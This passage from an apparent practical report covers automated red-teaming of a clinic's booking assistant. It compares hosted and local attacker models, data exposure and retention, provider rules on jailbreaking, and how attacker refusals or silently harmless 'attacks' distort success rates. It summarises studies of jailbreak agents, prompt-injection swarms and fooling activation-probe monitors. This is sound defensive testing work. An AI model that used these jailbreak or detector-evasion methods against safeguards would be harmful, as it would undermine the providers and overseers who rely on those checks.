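| Instructions for making a weapon | No | Very likely | Local, or the tool vendor's servers |
| A dose of a prescription drug | Slightly | Possibly | Either |
| Off-topic chat or praise for a rival clinic | Slightly | No | Hosted |

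Test prompts about weapons reveal almost nothing about the clinic, but requesting them from an outside model company could endanger the clinic's account there. Test prompts about patient records read like ordinary customer service and are unlikely to alarm anyone, but they work best when written with a detailed description of the clinic's systems. A tester who sorts prompts only by how shocking they look would therefore send the more revealing requests to the outside company.

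The tool may not allow the split the tester wants. Promptfoo's free edition runs its tests for unauthorised data access only on the vendor's servers, so the clinic would have to write its own tests for a local attacker model. It would also need two scans, because Promptfoo includes the "purpose" description in its hosted generation requests. The hosted scan should have a vague description, such as "a booking assistant for a small business", and the local scan should have the full one. Both scans need a local grader if the assistant's replies are to stay in the building.

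This arrangement protects the most revealing descriptions and still uses the vendor's newest techniques for the rest. It requires a local model and nearly all the set-up work that comes with one, and the hosted half remains exposed to refusals, retirement and unannounced changes. It also makes the total ASR harder to interpret. Suppose that in January the hosted attacks succeed on 10 of 25 goals and the local ones on 5 of 25, for a total of 30 percent. By June the vendor has improved its attacker model, and the hosted attacks succeed on 15 goals while the local ones still succeed on 5. The total rises to 40 percent although the assistant hasn't changed, so the clinic should report the two rates separately.

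### Generating once and reusing the prompts

In the other mixed arrangement, a hosted model writes the attack prompts once, the tester saves them, and every later run sends the saved text from the tester's own machine.

Several tools already work this way. TAPCached saves the tester from running TAP's two extra models, and NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* lists it in the default scan of a commercial product that runs garak, along with saved prompts from GCG and another attack, AutoDAN. Mazeika and colleagues made test-case generation a separate step in HarmBench, before the target answers anything. Red Hat's software skips generation if the customer supplies a file of prompts, and by default it reuses earlier prompts when the harm categories are the same. That default helps a customer compare June with January, but one who wants fresh attacks in June has to turn it off.

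If the clinic reuses the January attacks, it needs the vendor for one day, sees any refusals before the test starts, and can fill the gaps by hand. The vendor can then retire the model or close the account without affecting the June test. The clinic doesn't need a graphics card to generate attacks, although a local grader may need one. If the clinic leaves its own details out of the January request and grades locally, the vendor never learns anything important about the assistant.

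Reusing prompts can't undo the first exposure, however. Whatever the clinic put in the January request has already left the clinic, and prompts written from a vague description will be less specific. The saved prompts are also static. TAPCached, for example, replays the results of an adaptive search run earlier against another model. Those prompts may still work on the clinic's assistant, but the run won't adjust them if they fail. They also become outdated, and the clinic's developers may unintentionally fix the assistant's responses to only the 50 prompts they have seen.

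The clinic could combine both, using saved prompts from a hosted model for the general tests and a local model for the adaptive conversations about patient records. Because the saved prompts stay fixed, the clinic could use them for a comparison in June. The adaptive tests would still depend on how well a model that fits on the clinic's hardware can attack.

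## What data leaves the organisation, and who keeps it

Generating attack prompts locally keeps them private only until the tool sends them to the target. If the clinic's booking assistant runs on Claude, Anthropic receives every attack prompt and produces every reply, even if a local model wrote the attacks. A local attacker model can still keep the description of the assistant from other companies, and a local grader can keep them from seeing which attacks worked.

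### What each step sends

Promptfoo publishes a list of the data its tool sends at each step. The table applies this list to two testers, one with no model account and one who has set an OpenAI key.

| Step | What the tool sends | Recipient with no model account | Recipient with an OpenAI key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in the set-up forms | The assistant's address, example requests and any credentials typed in | Promptfoo | Promptfoo |
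| Writing attacks | The purpose description and test settings, plus the tester's email if Promptfoo does the writing | Promptfoo | OpenAI, and Promptfoo for the tests that need its servers |
| Poisoning documents | Whole documents and the goal of the attack | Promptfoo | Promptfoo |
| Attacking the assistant | The attack prompts | Whoever runs the assistant's model | Whoever runs the assistant's model |
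| Grading | The attack prompt, the assistant's reply and the grading criteria | Promptfoo | OpenAI |
| Usage statistics | Commands and types of test, sometimes with the tester's email | Promptfoo | Promptfoo |

The set-up forms can expose the clinic's credentials before the first attack. To connect the tool to the assistant, the tester may enter an authorisation header, a line of text that proves the sender may use the assistant. Promptfoo doesn't send keys stored in the computer's environment variables, but it treats credentials pasted into a form like any other text, so they may reach its servers or stay in files on the laptop. The company tells users not to enter real secrets. The clinic could create a key that works only on a test copy of the assistant and cancel it after the run.

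Promptfoo collects the tester's email address to track usage. An address at the clinic's own domain would identify the clinic, even if the tester described the target only as "a booking assistant for a small business".

The poisoning command adds misleading material to a document to test an assistant that looks up answers in such documents. Promptfoo always uploads the complete document to its own servers for this command, even if the tester has set a model key. If the clinic's assistant answers questions from a staff handbook, this test sends Promptfoo the whole handbook.

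The table omits adaptive attacks because the data they send depends on the strategy. According to a June 2026 copy of Promptfoo's *Security Policy*, hosted multi-turn attacks may receive the conversation so far, or the assistant's replies, when the strategy needs them. If the tool sends the whole conversation with each request and the assistant reveals a patient's name in the third of ten replies, the name goes out with each of the seven remaining requests.

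Grading is probably the riskiest step for the clinic, because the reply to a successful attack contains something it shouldn't, which on the live assistant could be a real patient's appointment. The simplest protection is to test a copy of the assistant that holds only invented patient records.

### Why the purpose description is sensitive

A description that helps the attacker model choose what to attack would also help a human attacker. For example, the clinic might write that the assistant can read the appointment system, must never reveal another patient's booking, and asks for a date of birth first, and that patient numbers consist of two letters and six digits.

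An attacker who read this would know what is worth stealing and that only a date of birth protects it. Many people's dates of birth are easy to find on social media. The number format helps too, because if the clinic issues patient numbers in order, an attacker who is also a patient can count upwards from their own.

A patient could learn some of the description by chatting with the assistant, but that would take time and leave traces in the clinic's logs. The grading records are more dangerous than the description because they show which attacks worked, and the set-up forms may contain the assistant's address and a working key. Someone who stole all three from one company's servers would hardly need to probe the assistant. The likelihood of this harm depends on how long and how securely the recipient keeps the material.

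### What the off switch leaves on

Promptfoo describes its switch for turning off remote generation as "not a network isolation guarantee". The switch stops the hosted generation it covers, but usage statistics, account and licence checks, sharing, and syncing with Promptfoo Cloud continue, as do test requests sent from the set-up forms. A tester who turns off remote generation and then checks the connection to the assistant under test may therefore still send Promptfoo the assistant's address and credentials.

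Promptfoo has a separate setting for turning off usage statistics, but using it sends Promptfoo a single record of the opt-out, which may include the tester's email. Promptfoo's share command also uploads results, so sharing a report with a colleague this way can undo the protection of running attacks and grading entirely on local models.

Promptfoo lists five settings for offline use and warns that they "are not a network firewall". If part of the tool ignores one of its off switches and sends data to Promptfoo anyway, the company usually treats this as a product or privacy bug, not a security breach. That is reasonable for the maker of a developer tool, but a hospital security officer would probably want a stronger guarantee.

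The clinic's own firewall gives a firmer guarantee. Promptfoo lists three addresses that its tool contacts: one for generation and grading, one for recording consent to harmful tests, and one for usage statistics. Blocking them would stop much of the traffic, but a rule that blocks everything except the assistant and the clinic's own models is safer because it still works if the list is incomplete.

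Testers who use the hosted service should also check how Promptfoo handles encrypted connections. By default, it may relax its checks of certificates, which prove that a server is genuine, to stay compatible with corporate proxies. Promptfoo advises users who need strict checks to turn them on.

### How long recipients keep ordinary requests

Promptfoo explains what data it receives more clearly than how long it keeps that data. Its *Privacy Notice* (2026), last updated on 13 March, gives no retention period for prompts or replies sent for hosted generation and grading. The only period it gives is two weeks, for results that a user chooses to share.

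The notice also covers only people who use the service for personal, family or household purposes, and excludes data that Promptfoo processes for business customers. The clinic would have to look for its terms in a contract, and a user of the free edition may not have one. The notice allows Promptfoo to disclose the personal information it covers to other companies in its corporate group, which now includes OpenAI, and to vendors that supply AI platforms.

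Anthropic normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Both companies say they don't train models on this data unless the customer agrees.

The 30-day figure doesn't cover everything. OpenAI's Responses API, an interface for generating text, separately stores responses for at least 30 days unless the tester turns storage off. OpenAI also keeps data from batch jobs, which handle many requests together, until the customer deletes it. Batches suit a static attack set, since the tester wants several hundred prompts and doesn't need them immediately, so a tester who forgets to delete the data can easily leave the whole set on OpenAI's servers.

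### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider doesn't store prompts and responses after answering, apart from stated exceptions. OpenAI requires prior approval for ZDR, and Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation through its sales team. The clinic's agreement with either company would not cover requests it sends to Promptfoo's servers.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists several exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR) that matter to a red-teamer. ZDR doesn't cover Claude's web console, where a tester might try out a few attack prompts by hand. It doesn't cover batch jobs either, which Anthropic keeps for 29 days. The API still accepts batches from ZDR customers, so a tester can submit one without noticing that the agreement doesn't cover it. Anthropic also keeps its safety classifiers' results. Claude on Amazon Bedrock follows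 Amazon's retention policy instead.

If a clinic in the United States sends real patient data in its requests, HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires a contract called a business associate agreement. Both companies offer one, and Anthropic says that a customer with this agreement doesn't also need ZDR. Anthropic's HIPAA option relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs instead of immediate deletion, and an administrator can't turn it off once the clinic has turned it on.

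The most important exception is flagged content, the inputs or outputs that a provider's safety systems mark as possible policy violations. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, even under ZDR or a HIPAA agreement. Under its standard policy, it may also keep the classifiers' scores for up to seven years.

### Why red-team prompts trigger flags

Red-team prompts are among the most likely to trigger a flag, because the attacker model writes them to resemble misuse. A classifier usually cannot distinguish a clinic's test request for weapon-making instructions from a real one. Zero data retention (ZDR) therefore protects the clinic's ordinary traffic better than its red-team traffic.

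A request for test prompts about weapons may include the clinic's purpose description, and Anthropic may keep everything in a flagged session. Suppose, for illustration, that the clinic sends 50 generation requests containing the description, and the classifiers flag each one independently with a probability of 2 percent. The chance that at least one is flagged is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. The true flag rate for requests about weapons could be much higher. The clinic can reduce this risk by leaving the description out of the requests most likely to be flagged.

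Running the attacker model locally keeps only the generation requests in-house. If the assistant runs on Claude under the clinic's account, the attack prompts sent to it still pass through Anthropic's classifiers. If a session is flagged, Anthropic could keep it for two years, including the assistant's standing instructions, which it already receives every day.

### The newest models, and the case for keeping logs

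Anthropic introduced a broader exception on 9 June 2026, requiring 30-day retention for the models it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the corresponding Mythos models, which only approved partners can use. The rule applies on every platform that offers these models, including Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon holds the data. According to Anthropic, a clinic with a business associate agreement can use them through the HIPAA-ready API, but the 30-day retention still applies. Other Claude models keep the customer's existing retention settings, so a tester with ZDR could use one of those as the attacker model.

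Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains the rule by saying that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker may send hundreds of variations of one prompt. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gives another example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Somebody might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then ask about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question is ordinary, but together they may point to a planned attack.

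This is a good argument, because a provider that deletes the text can still count the requests its classifiers flagged but can't later connect questions that looked innocent when they arrived. Anthropic also expected the rule to cost it business, which makes the stated motive more believable. In a risk report that Axios quotes, the company called it "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers".

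An automated red-team run looks very much like Anthropic's example. The clinic's January test made ten attempts at each of 50 goals, and Promptfoo offers best-of-N as one of its strategies. Software designed to detect this pattern should also detect it in the clinic's traffic.

Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and each access is recorded in a log that they can't alter.

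Customers still objected to the retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted their internal use. Despite the headline, 30-day retention is still the default, but Anthropic now lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic may withdraw this temporary arrangement, including in response to misuse. The clinic would need to ask whether red-teaming counts as an internal business application.

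### Scanning without keeping

Both companies are now trying to scan a customer's traffic over time without holding the text themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and alert the customer, whose staff review the alerts. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026.

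OpenAI's version is Private Safety Processing. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 19 August 2026) explains that OpenAI's existing safety systems for zero data retention evaluate each interaction separately, while the new one looks for patterns across related interactions. The text stays either on servers the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI learns the type and severity of an alert and can use that to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff don't see the text unless the customer chooses to share it.

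OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Its developer documentation now lists the system as an option for zero data retention (ZDR) customers and refers to an appendix of the white paper. Customers have to provide their own storage and meet other technical requirements. A hospital group could probably do this, but a small clinic might not be able to.

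The software still has to read the text to scan it, so these promises mainly limit what employees can see. They also don't hide that something looked like an attack. A red-team run under Private Safety Processing could still send OpenAI an alert about the clinic's account.

ZDR approval from OpenAI doesn't guarantee ZDR on every model either. The company reserves the right to make models ineligible for particular customers, after telling them in writing. It then has two ways of keeping their data:

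- Under private retention, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and its staff don't review it unless the law requires them to.
- Under safety retention, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag, and people may read it.

Safety retention would be the worse outcome for a red-teamer, because it applies to exactly the prompts that a red-team run produces.

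### Court orders

A court can override a provider's deletion schedule. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer ChatGPT conversations and API traffic from customers without a zero-data-retention agreement. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but the logs it had already saved remained available for the case.

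If an API customer ran a red-team test in June 2025, the preservation order meant that OpenAI would not delete the responses in July as it normally would. This is not evidence that anyone misused red-team data. The order excluded customers with zero data retention (ZDR), which is a strong practical argument for ZDR, since a company can't preserve text it never stored.

Promptfoo's privacy notice also allows disclosure to comply with court orders. Courts can order the disclosure of locally kept records too. A patient whose data leaked could sue the clinic and ask for its red-team logs, which might show that the clinic knew about the weakness.

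### Illegal images and dangerous instructions

Providers have a legal duty to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and in the United States they report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI scans the images and files that customers upload. If its classifier flags an image as possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, even under zero data retention (ZDR) or private retention.

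This exception is unlikely to affect the clinic's text-only test. It matters more for tests of image generators, because a hosted grader receives the target's images. If an attack produced an abusive image, the tool could upload it for grading, and the provider would have to treat it like any other such upload. A local grader keeps the image from an outside company but doesn't make it legal to create or keep. Testers should get legal advice before running such a test with either kind of grader.

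With hazardous technical content, the target's reply is usually more dangerous than the attack prompt. A request for instructions on making a pathogen contains little useful information, but a successful answer might help someone make one. Hosted grading copies both the prompt and the answer to another company's servers.

For the clinic's assistant this risk is small, since a model that books appointments is unlikely to output anything a determined person couldn't find elsewhere. The risk is greater for a developer testing a powerful unreleased model before adding safeguards, because a log of successful attacks could contain instructions that nobody outside the developer has seen. Grading the replies locally avoids the extra copy, but the developer still has to protect its own log.

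Anthropic plans to monitor specifically for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, so a developer that used a hosted Claude model to write or grade tests of those capabilities would probably trigger alerts.

### Held-out tests

A held-out test consists of prompts that a model's developer hasn't seen. Its value depends on secrecy, because a developer that has the prompts can train the model to refuse those particular requests without making it safer in general.

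An independent laboratory might compare the safety of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google using 500 secret attack prompts written by an OpenAI model. OpenAI's servers would then have processed every prompt before the test began, while Anthropic and Google would have received none. The same would be true if the laboratory used Promptfoo's hosted service, because OpenAI owns Promptfoo. Even if nobody at OpenAI looked at the prompts, the laboratory would struggle to prove that the comparison was fair.

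Generating prompts locally would keep them from a hosted model's developer only until the first test, because the laboratory has to send the prompts to the model to test it. To test the next version, the laboratory would need either new prompts or a contract that bars the developer from using the old ones. Zero data retention (ZDR) would help, although flagged prompts could still remain on the developer's servers.

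The companies promise not to train on API data, so they are unlikely to use the prompts deliberately. But a developer could still respond to an attack without training the model. For example, a reviewer might see a flagged attack, and the company might then adjust a filter to block it. This would benefit the public but also inflate the next score on the same test.

In one documented case, which concerned mathematics rather than red-teaming, a developer had access to a test. In January 2025, the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath benchmark and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and Epoch was preparing a separate set that OpenAI hadn't seen. Nobody showed that OpenAI had misused the problems, but the disclosure made people doubt OpenAI's scores. The clinic has less to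 worry about, because no model developer has much reason to prepare for 50 questions about one booking assistant.

### Leaks of similar data

In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken data from Mixpanel, which supplied its web analytics. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API users, but no prompts or responses. The incident did not concern red-teaming in particular, but a hosted red-team run sends out the same kinds of data. Usage statistics from a red-team tool carry a similar risk, since they can show who is testing and which types of attack they use.

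The other incident did expose prompts. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone online could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it. If a tester had been using DeepSeek's service to write attacks at that time, the logs could have included the purpose description and the attacks based on it.

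## Whether hosted models will write attack prompts, and how good local ones are

A tester who accepts the data exposure of hosted generation still needs the provider's permission and a model that will write the attack prompts. A model may refuse a request that its provider allows, or comply with one that breaks the provider's rules. Local generation isn't subject to a hosting provider's rules, but a local model may also refuse, or may write less effective attacks.

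### Attacking a provider's model, or using it to attack something else

People use "red-teaming with Claude" to mean two different activities. If the clinic's assistant runs on Claude and the tester tries to get weapon-making instructions out of it, the tester is attacking Anthropic's safeguards. If the assistant runs on a downloaded model, the tester might instead ask Claude to write a message that might extract another patient's appointment. That message attacks the clinic's own safeguard, so the clinic can authorise the test.

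Providers explicitly restrict attacks on their own models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits bypassing the guardrails in its products, for example by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits content that helps people bypass safety filters, whether on Google's services or others. Google may make exceptions for scientific work, or where the benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm.

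The rules on writing attacks against the tester's own system are more scattered. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers red-team their applications, and OpenAI points them to Promptfoo, on condition that they submit only assets they own or have permission to test. Promptfoo uses OpenAI's models as attackers by default, so it would be odd for OpenAI to ban people for using it as intended. OpenAI doesn't define "unsolicited safety testing", but the term probably doesn't cover the clinic's test of its own assistant.

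Anthropic's permission is narrower. Its ban on compromising computer systems exempts security testing of systems that the user owns or is authorised by the owner to test. That exemption fits an attempt to reach the clinic's appointment records much better than a request for fifty hateful messages. Anthropic's rules on hateful content have no similar exemption, although a test prompt arguably doesn't promote hatred. Anthropic also forbids users to circumvent "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services".

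The table applies these rules to the clinic, assuming that Claude writes the attack prompts. Anthropic has not ruled on these cases, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Goal of the attack | What the assistant runs on | Whose safeguard is under attack | Likely position under Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another patient's appointment | A downloaded model | The clinic's | Allowed, as a test of a system the clinic owns |
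| Another patient's appointment | Claude | Mainly the clinic's | Probably allowed |
| Weapon-making instructions | Claude | Anthropic's | Needs Anthropic's authorisation |
| Weapon-making instructions | An OpenAI model | OpenAI's | May break the rule on other platforms' guardrails, and OpenAI's own rules |
| Weapon-making instructions | A downloaded model | The model developer's | Unclear |

The clinic can't avoid these rules by using Claude through Amazon Bedrock, because Anthropic also applies them to customers of cloud providers and resellers. An intermediary may add its own rules. OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one account, requires approval before any red-teaming, on the grounds that most providers' terms don't support it. Customers who red-team without approval may lose access to a model, a provider or the whole platform.

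Providers also limit how a tester can use the prompts afterwards. If the clinic has a hosted model write 50 attacks, the provider's terms may restrict training its assistant to refuse them. Anthropic forbids training an AI model on Claude's outputs without its authorisation. OpenAI restricts training models meant as substitutes for its own, even on outputs from an evaluation. These restrictions don't prevent the clinic from reusing saved prompts as a test, but it should read its contract before fine-tuning a downloaded model on them.

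### Verification programmes and authorised jailbreaking

Anthropic loosens its safeguards for some customers it has checked. *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program. One tier, Red Team Access, covers authorised penetration testing (breaking into a computer system with the owner's consent), red-teaming and adversary emulation, in which testers copy the methods of known attackers. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program does something similar for biology.

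In these tiers, "red-teaming" mostly has its older meaning of attacking computer systems. Approval could help a tester who wants Claude to look for ways into the clinic's booking database, but it wouldn't obviously help one who needs hateful messages or bad medical advice. The usage policy still applies in full. Participants also give up some privacy because Anthropic requires them to have data retention switched on, and a customer with zero data retention has to set up a separate workspace.

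Researchers who want to attack Claude itself can apply to a separate scheme, Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty program*, which invites reports of universal jailbreaks (techniques that work across many prompts and subjects) and gives accepted participants free access to a model for this work. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, its ordinary route for reporting security flaws, excludes adversarial testing of its models.

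None of this suits the clinic very well. It isn't looking for universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) mentions only government customers. OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners, and may set written terms, but a clinic with one IT person is unlikely to become a partner. Its best option is probably to describe the planned test to the provider and get a written answer before running it.

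### How often providers suspend accounts

Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the same period it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, equal to about 11 percent of the appeals and 0.4 percent of the bans. Some of the appeals may concern earlier bans.

A red-teamer can't learn much from these figures. They include bans for every cause, including breaches of the consumer terms and use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and Anthropic doesn't separate business accounts from personal ones. The small number of appeals doesn't show that the other bans were correct, since someone running thousands of spam accounts has little reason to appeal. No provider is known to have published a figure for red-teamers. Promptfoo's warning that Anthropic may disable accounts is consistent with Anthropic's stated powers, but nobody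 outside the company can say how likely that is.

Short of a ban, Anthropic may warn a customer or slow, limit or suspend their access, and it tells users that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". OpenAI lets customers appeal. Google's help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, describes a combination of automated systems and human review, and lists prompt injection among the behaviour Google looks for.

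Opening a second account for testing is a risky way to protect the clinic's main one. Anthropic forbids customers from using multiple accounts to avoid detection or returning through another account after a ban. If a test got one of the clinic's accounts banned, having the booking assistant on a separate account might not keep the assistant running.

### The safe-harbour proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., March 2024) argued that AI companies' terms discouraged independent testing because a company could respond by closing the researcher's account or taking legal action. It proposed a safe harbour, meaning a promise by companies to do neither to people who test in good faith.

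HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, now has a standard text for this, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith AI research from any of its own terms that would interfere with it, and promises not to sue the researcher. The protection may not extend to people who withhold their findings until somebody pays them, or who copy the system to build a competing product.

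The statement covers attacks on the company's own systems and explicitly doesn't bind anyone else, so it doesn't protect a researcher from the provider of a hosted model used to write the attacks. If the clinic adopted the statement, an outside researcher could attack the booking assistant without fear of action by the clinic, but Anthropic could still close the researcher's account for having Claude write the attacks.

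Since 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have given particular testers permission through bounties, verification programmes and individual exceptions, but their usage policies contain no general safe harbour. Accepted applicants are better protected than before, while a tester who starts work without approval has much the same legal position as in 2024.

### What a refusing attacker does to the results

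When the attacker model refuses to write a prompt, the test has one fewer attack, and the effect on the attack success rate (ASR) depends on how the tool records the refusal.

In the clinic's January run, attacks succeeded on 20 of 50 goals, or 40 percent. Suppose that in June the assistant is unchanged, but the attacker model now refuses to write prompts for 10 of the goals. The tool can drop those goals and divide the number of successes by 40, or count them as failed attacks and divide by 50.

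| How many of the 10 refused goals would have succeeded | Successes among the other 40 goals | ASR if the tool drops the refused goals | ASR if the tool counts them as failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 35% | 28% |
| 4 | 16 | 40% | 32% |
| 0 | 20 | 50% | 40% |

The correct attack success rate is 40 percent in every row. Dropping the refused goals gives that rate only if they are about as easy to achieve as the rest. Counting them as failures gives it only if every attack on them would have failed. Otherwise, it makes the assistant look safer than it is.

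The tester usually can't tell which row applies. Attacker models tend to refuse the most harmful goals, and an assistant built on a model with similar safety training may resist those goals too, which would put the clinic near the bottom row. If the refusals involve patient records, the clinic is probably closer to the top row, because little except its own instructions protects the records. An accurate report would therefore give the number of refusals and a range. With 14 successes and 10 refusals, the true rate is between 14 and 24 out of 50, or 28 to 48 percent.

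*ATTCK-R* (2026) reports that most of the instruction-tuned models it tested (trained to follow instructions, as nearly all chat models are) refused to act as the attacker. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes refused outright, and the software stopped because it couldn't parse the reply. At other times it filled in the required form correctly but wrote no real attack, which was worse because it produced long conversations with no attack in them. Careful prompting made these empty attacks less common, but not rare enough for the full experiment, and the researchers ended up using only Qwen-3 models.

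If the attacker model refuses outright, the test is missing from the results, but if it writes a harmless prompt instead of an attack, the test is recorded as a pass. For example, if a clinic asks for a message that might extract another patient's appointment and the attacker model writes "What is your privacy policy?", the clinic's assistant answers the question and the grader correctly records no failure. The tester can catch this only by reading some of the prompts.

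Refusals also reduce the number of attempts in adaptive attacks. An attack that works one time in twenty has about a 40 percent chance of succeeding in ten tries. If the attacker model refuses three times, the chance drops to 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 percent, even though the report still describes the test as ten turns.

In preliminary runs for *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 refused about 85 percent of requests to write attacks. Owiredu-Ashley then built a specialised attacker from Llama 3.1 70B, which lost only 3 of 115 rounds to refusals. All three were against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Owiredu-Ashley warns that they make Gemini look more resistant than it was. The effect can't have been large, since the paper's averages imply that Gemini faced 41 rounds in total. The experiment had only five conversations for each of three targets. The 85 percent figure matters more, but GPT-4 is an old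 model, and newer hosted models may refuse more or less often.

The same specialised attacker also had a fault that Owiredu-Ashley calls attacker drift. In conversations longer than about 15 turns, it gradually stopped pursuing its goal and copied the target's friendly tone, eventually thanking the target for its "thoughtful insights". Owiredu-Ashley shortened the conversations to ten turns and instructed the attacker not to mirror the target. A tester who reads only the final scores would mistake attacker drift for resistance by the target.

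Llama refused to write attack prompts even though it is an open-weight model, so researchers often choose attackers with weaker refusals. Testers who use these models are free of the provider's rules, but the law still applies. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, red-teaming a model with child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States, even if the material is simulated.

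### How strong open-weight attackers are

Promptfoo's claim that local models write much worse attacks can be tested if one study runs hosted and local attackers against the same targets. Attack success rates from separate studies aren't comparable because studies judge success differently. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examined 76 red-teaming studies and found that 23 adopted earlier definitions of harm, 18 relied on an existing model to judge it, 12 used harm ratings and only 3 used human annotators, with some studies combining methods.

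The most recent comparison, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), tested five attacker models against two Gemini targets in 100 invented scenarios. Each attacker had 150 attempts per scenario to make the target carry out an unrelated action by planting text in material the target was reading. The study reports the percentage of scenarios in which the target resisted the attack, so the table subtracts those figures from 100 to give the attacker's success rate.

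| Attacker | Weights | Success against Gemini 3.6 Flash | Success against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 97% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 91% | 3.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 83% | 0.9% |

Against the weaker target, the gap between the best hosted attacker and the best open-weight one was six points, which a clinic could reasonably ignore. Against the stronger target, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded about four times as often as Kimi K3. A top hosted model therefore seems to help most when the target is hard to break.

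The order of the other four attackers means little. Elsewhere in the same paper, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 89 percent against the weaker target instead of 83, which would put it above DeepSeek and level with GLM. The results do show that whether a model is hosted is a poor guide to its quality, because the best open-weight models did about as well as Google's smaller hosted model.

Kurakin and colleagues ran Gemini without its safety classifiers, which an ordinary customer may not be able to do, and gave the attackers harmless goals, which they had less reason to refuse. The study therefore measured attacking skill with most obstacles removed, and an outside tester who asked Gemini 4 Argon for prompts about weapons might get far less from it. The open-weight models can run locally in principle, but Kurakin and colleagues called them through hosted services, so the comparison doesn't show that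 anyone could run them in an office.

In an earlier study, *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025), an open-weight model was the most successful of four attackers. All four were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Each was given 70 harmful requests and held ten-turn conversations with nine target models. A request counted as a success if any of the nine targets gave a reply with the highest possible harm score.

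| Attacker | Weights | Requests that succeeded against at least one target |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Closed | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | Open | 13% |

The best and the worst attackers were both open-weight. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini are too close to separate with 70 requests, but Qwen3 clearly did worst, and Hagendorff and colleagues traced its failure to behaviour that had little to do with size. Qwen3 kept announcing its tactics to the target, and it sometimes confused the roles and defended the target instead of attacking it. A tester who had picked Qwen3 as a local attacker would have concluded that all nine targets were fairly safe.

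DeepSeek-R1 is impractical for the clinic to run, though. Its 671 billion parameters take about 336 GB of memory even at 4 bits each, which requires five H100 cards. Most models that a small organisation can run locally are much smaller, and the evidence on those is the least favourable to local generation.

*Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) compared how well GPT-5 and smaller open models could write text to fool a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, in this case to spot high-stakes conversations. When they tried to set off false alarms, 88 percent of GPT-5's attempts worked, against 17.5 percent for the best open model. GPT-5 also led at writing high-stakes text that the probe missed, but by less. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B had the most difficulty, so size didn't explain the ranking. Fooling a detector is, however, a different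 task from getting a chatbot to misbehave.

Attacker size didn't explain success rates in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) either. The study measured how often each of eight open-weight attackers could make two Llama targets give unfaithful answers. Phi-3.5-mini, one of the smallest attackers, succeeded 10 percent of the time against the smaller target and 13 percent against the larger. The much larger Qwen2-72B succeeded about 7 percent of the time against each, and Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 4 percent of the time against the smaller target and 3 percent against the larger.

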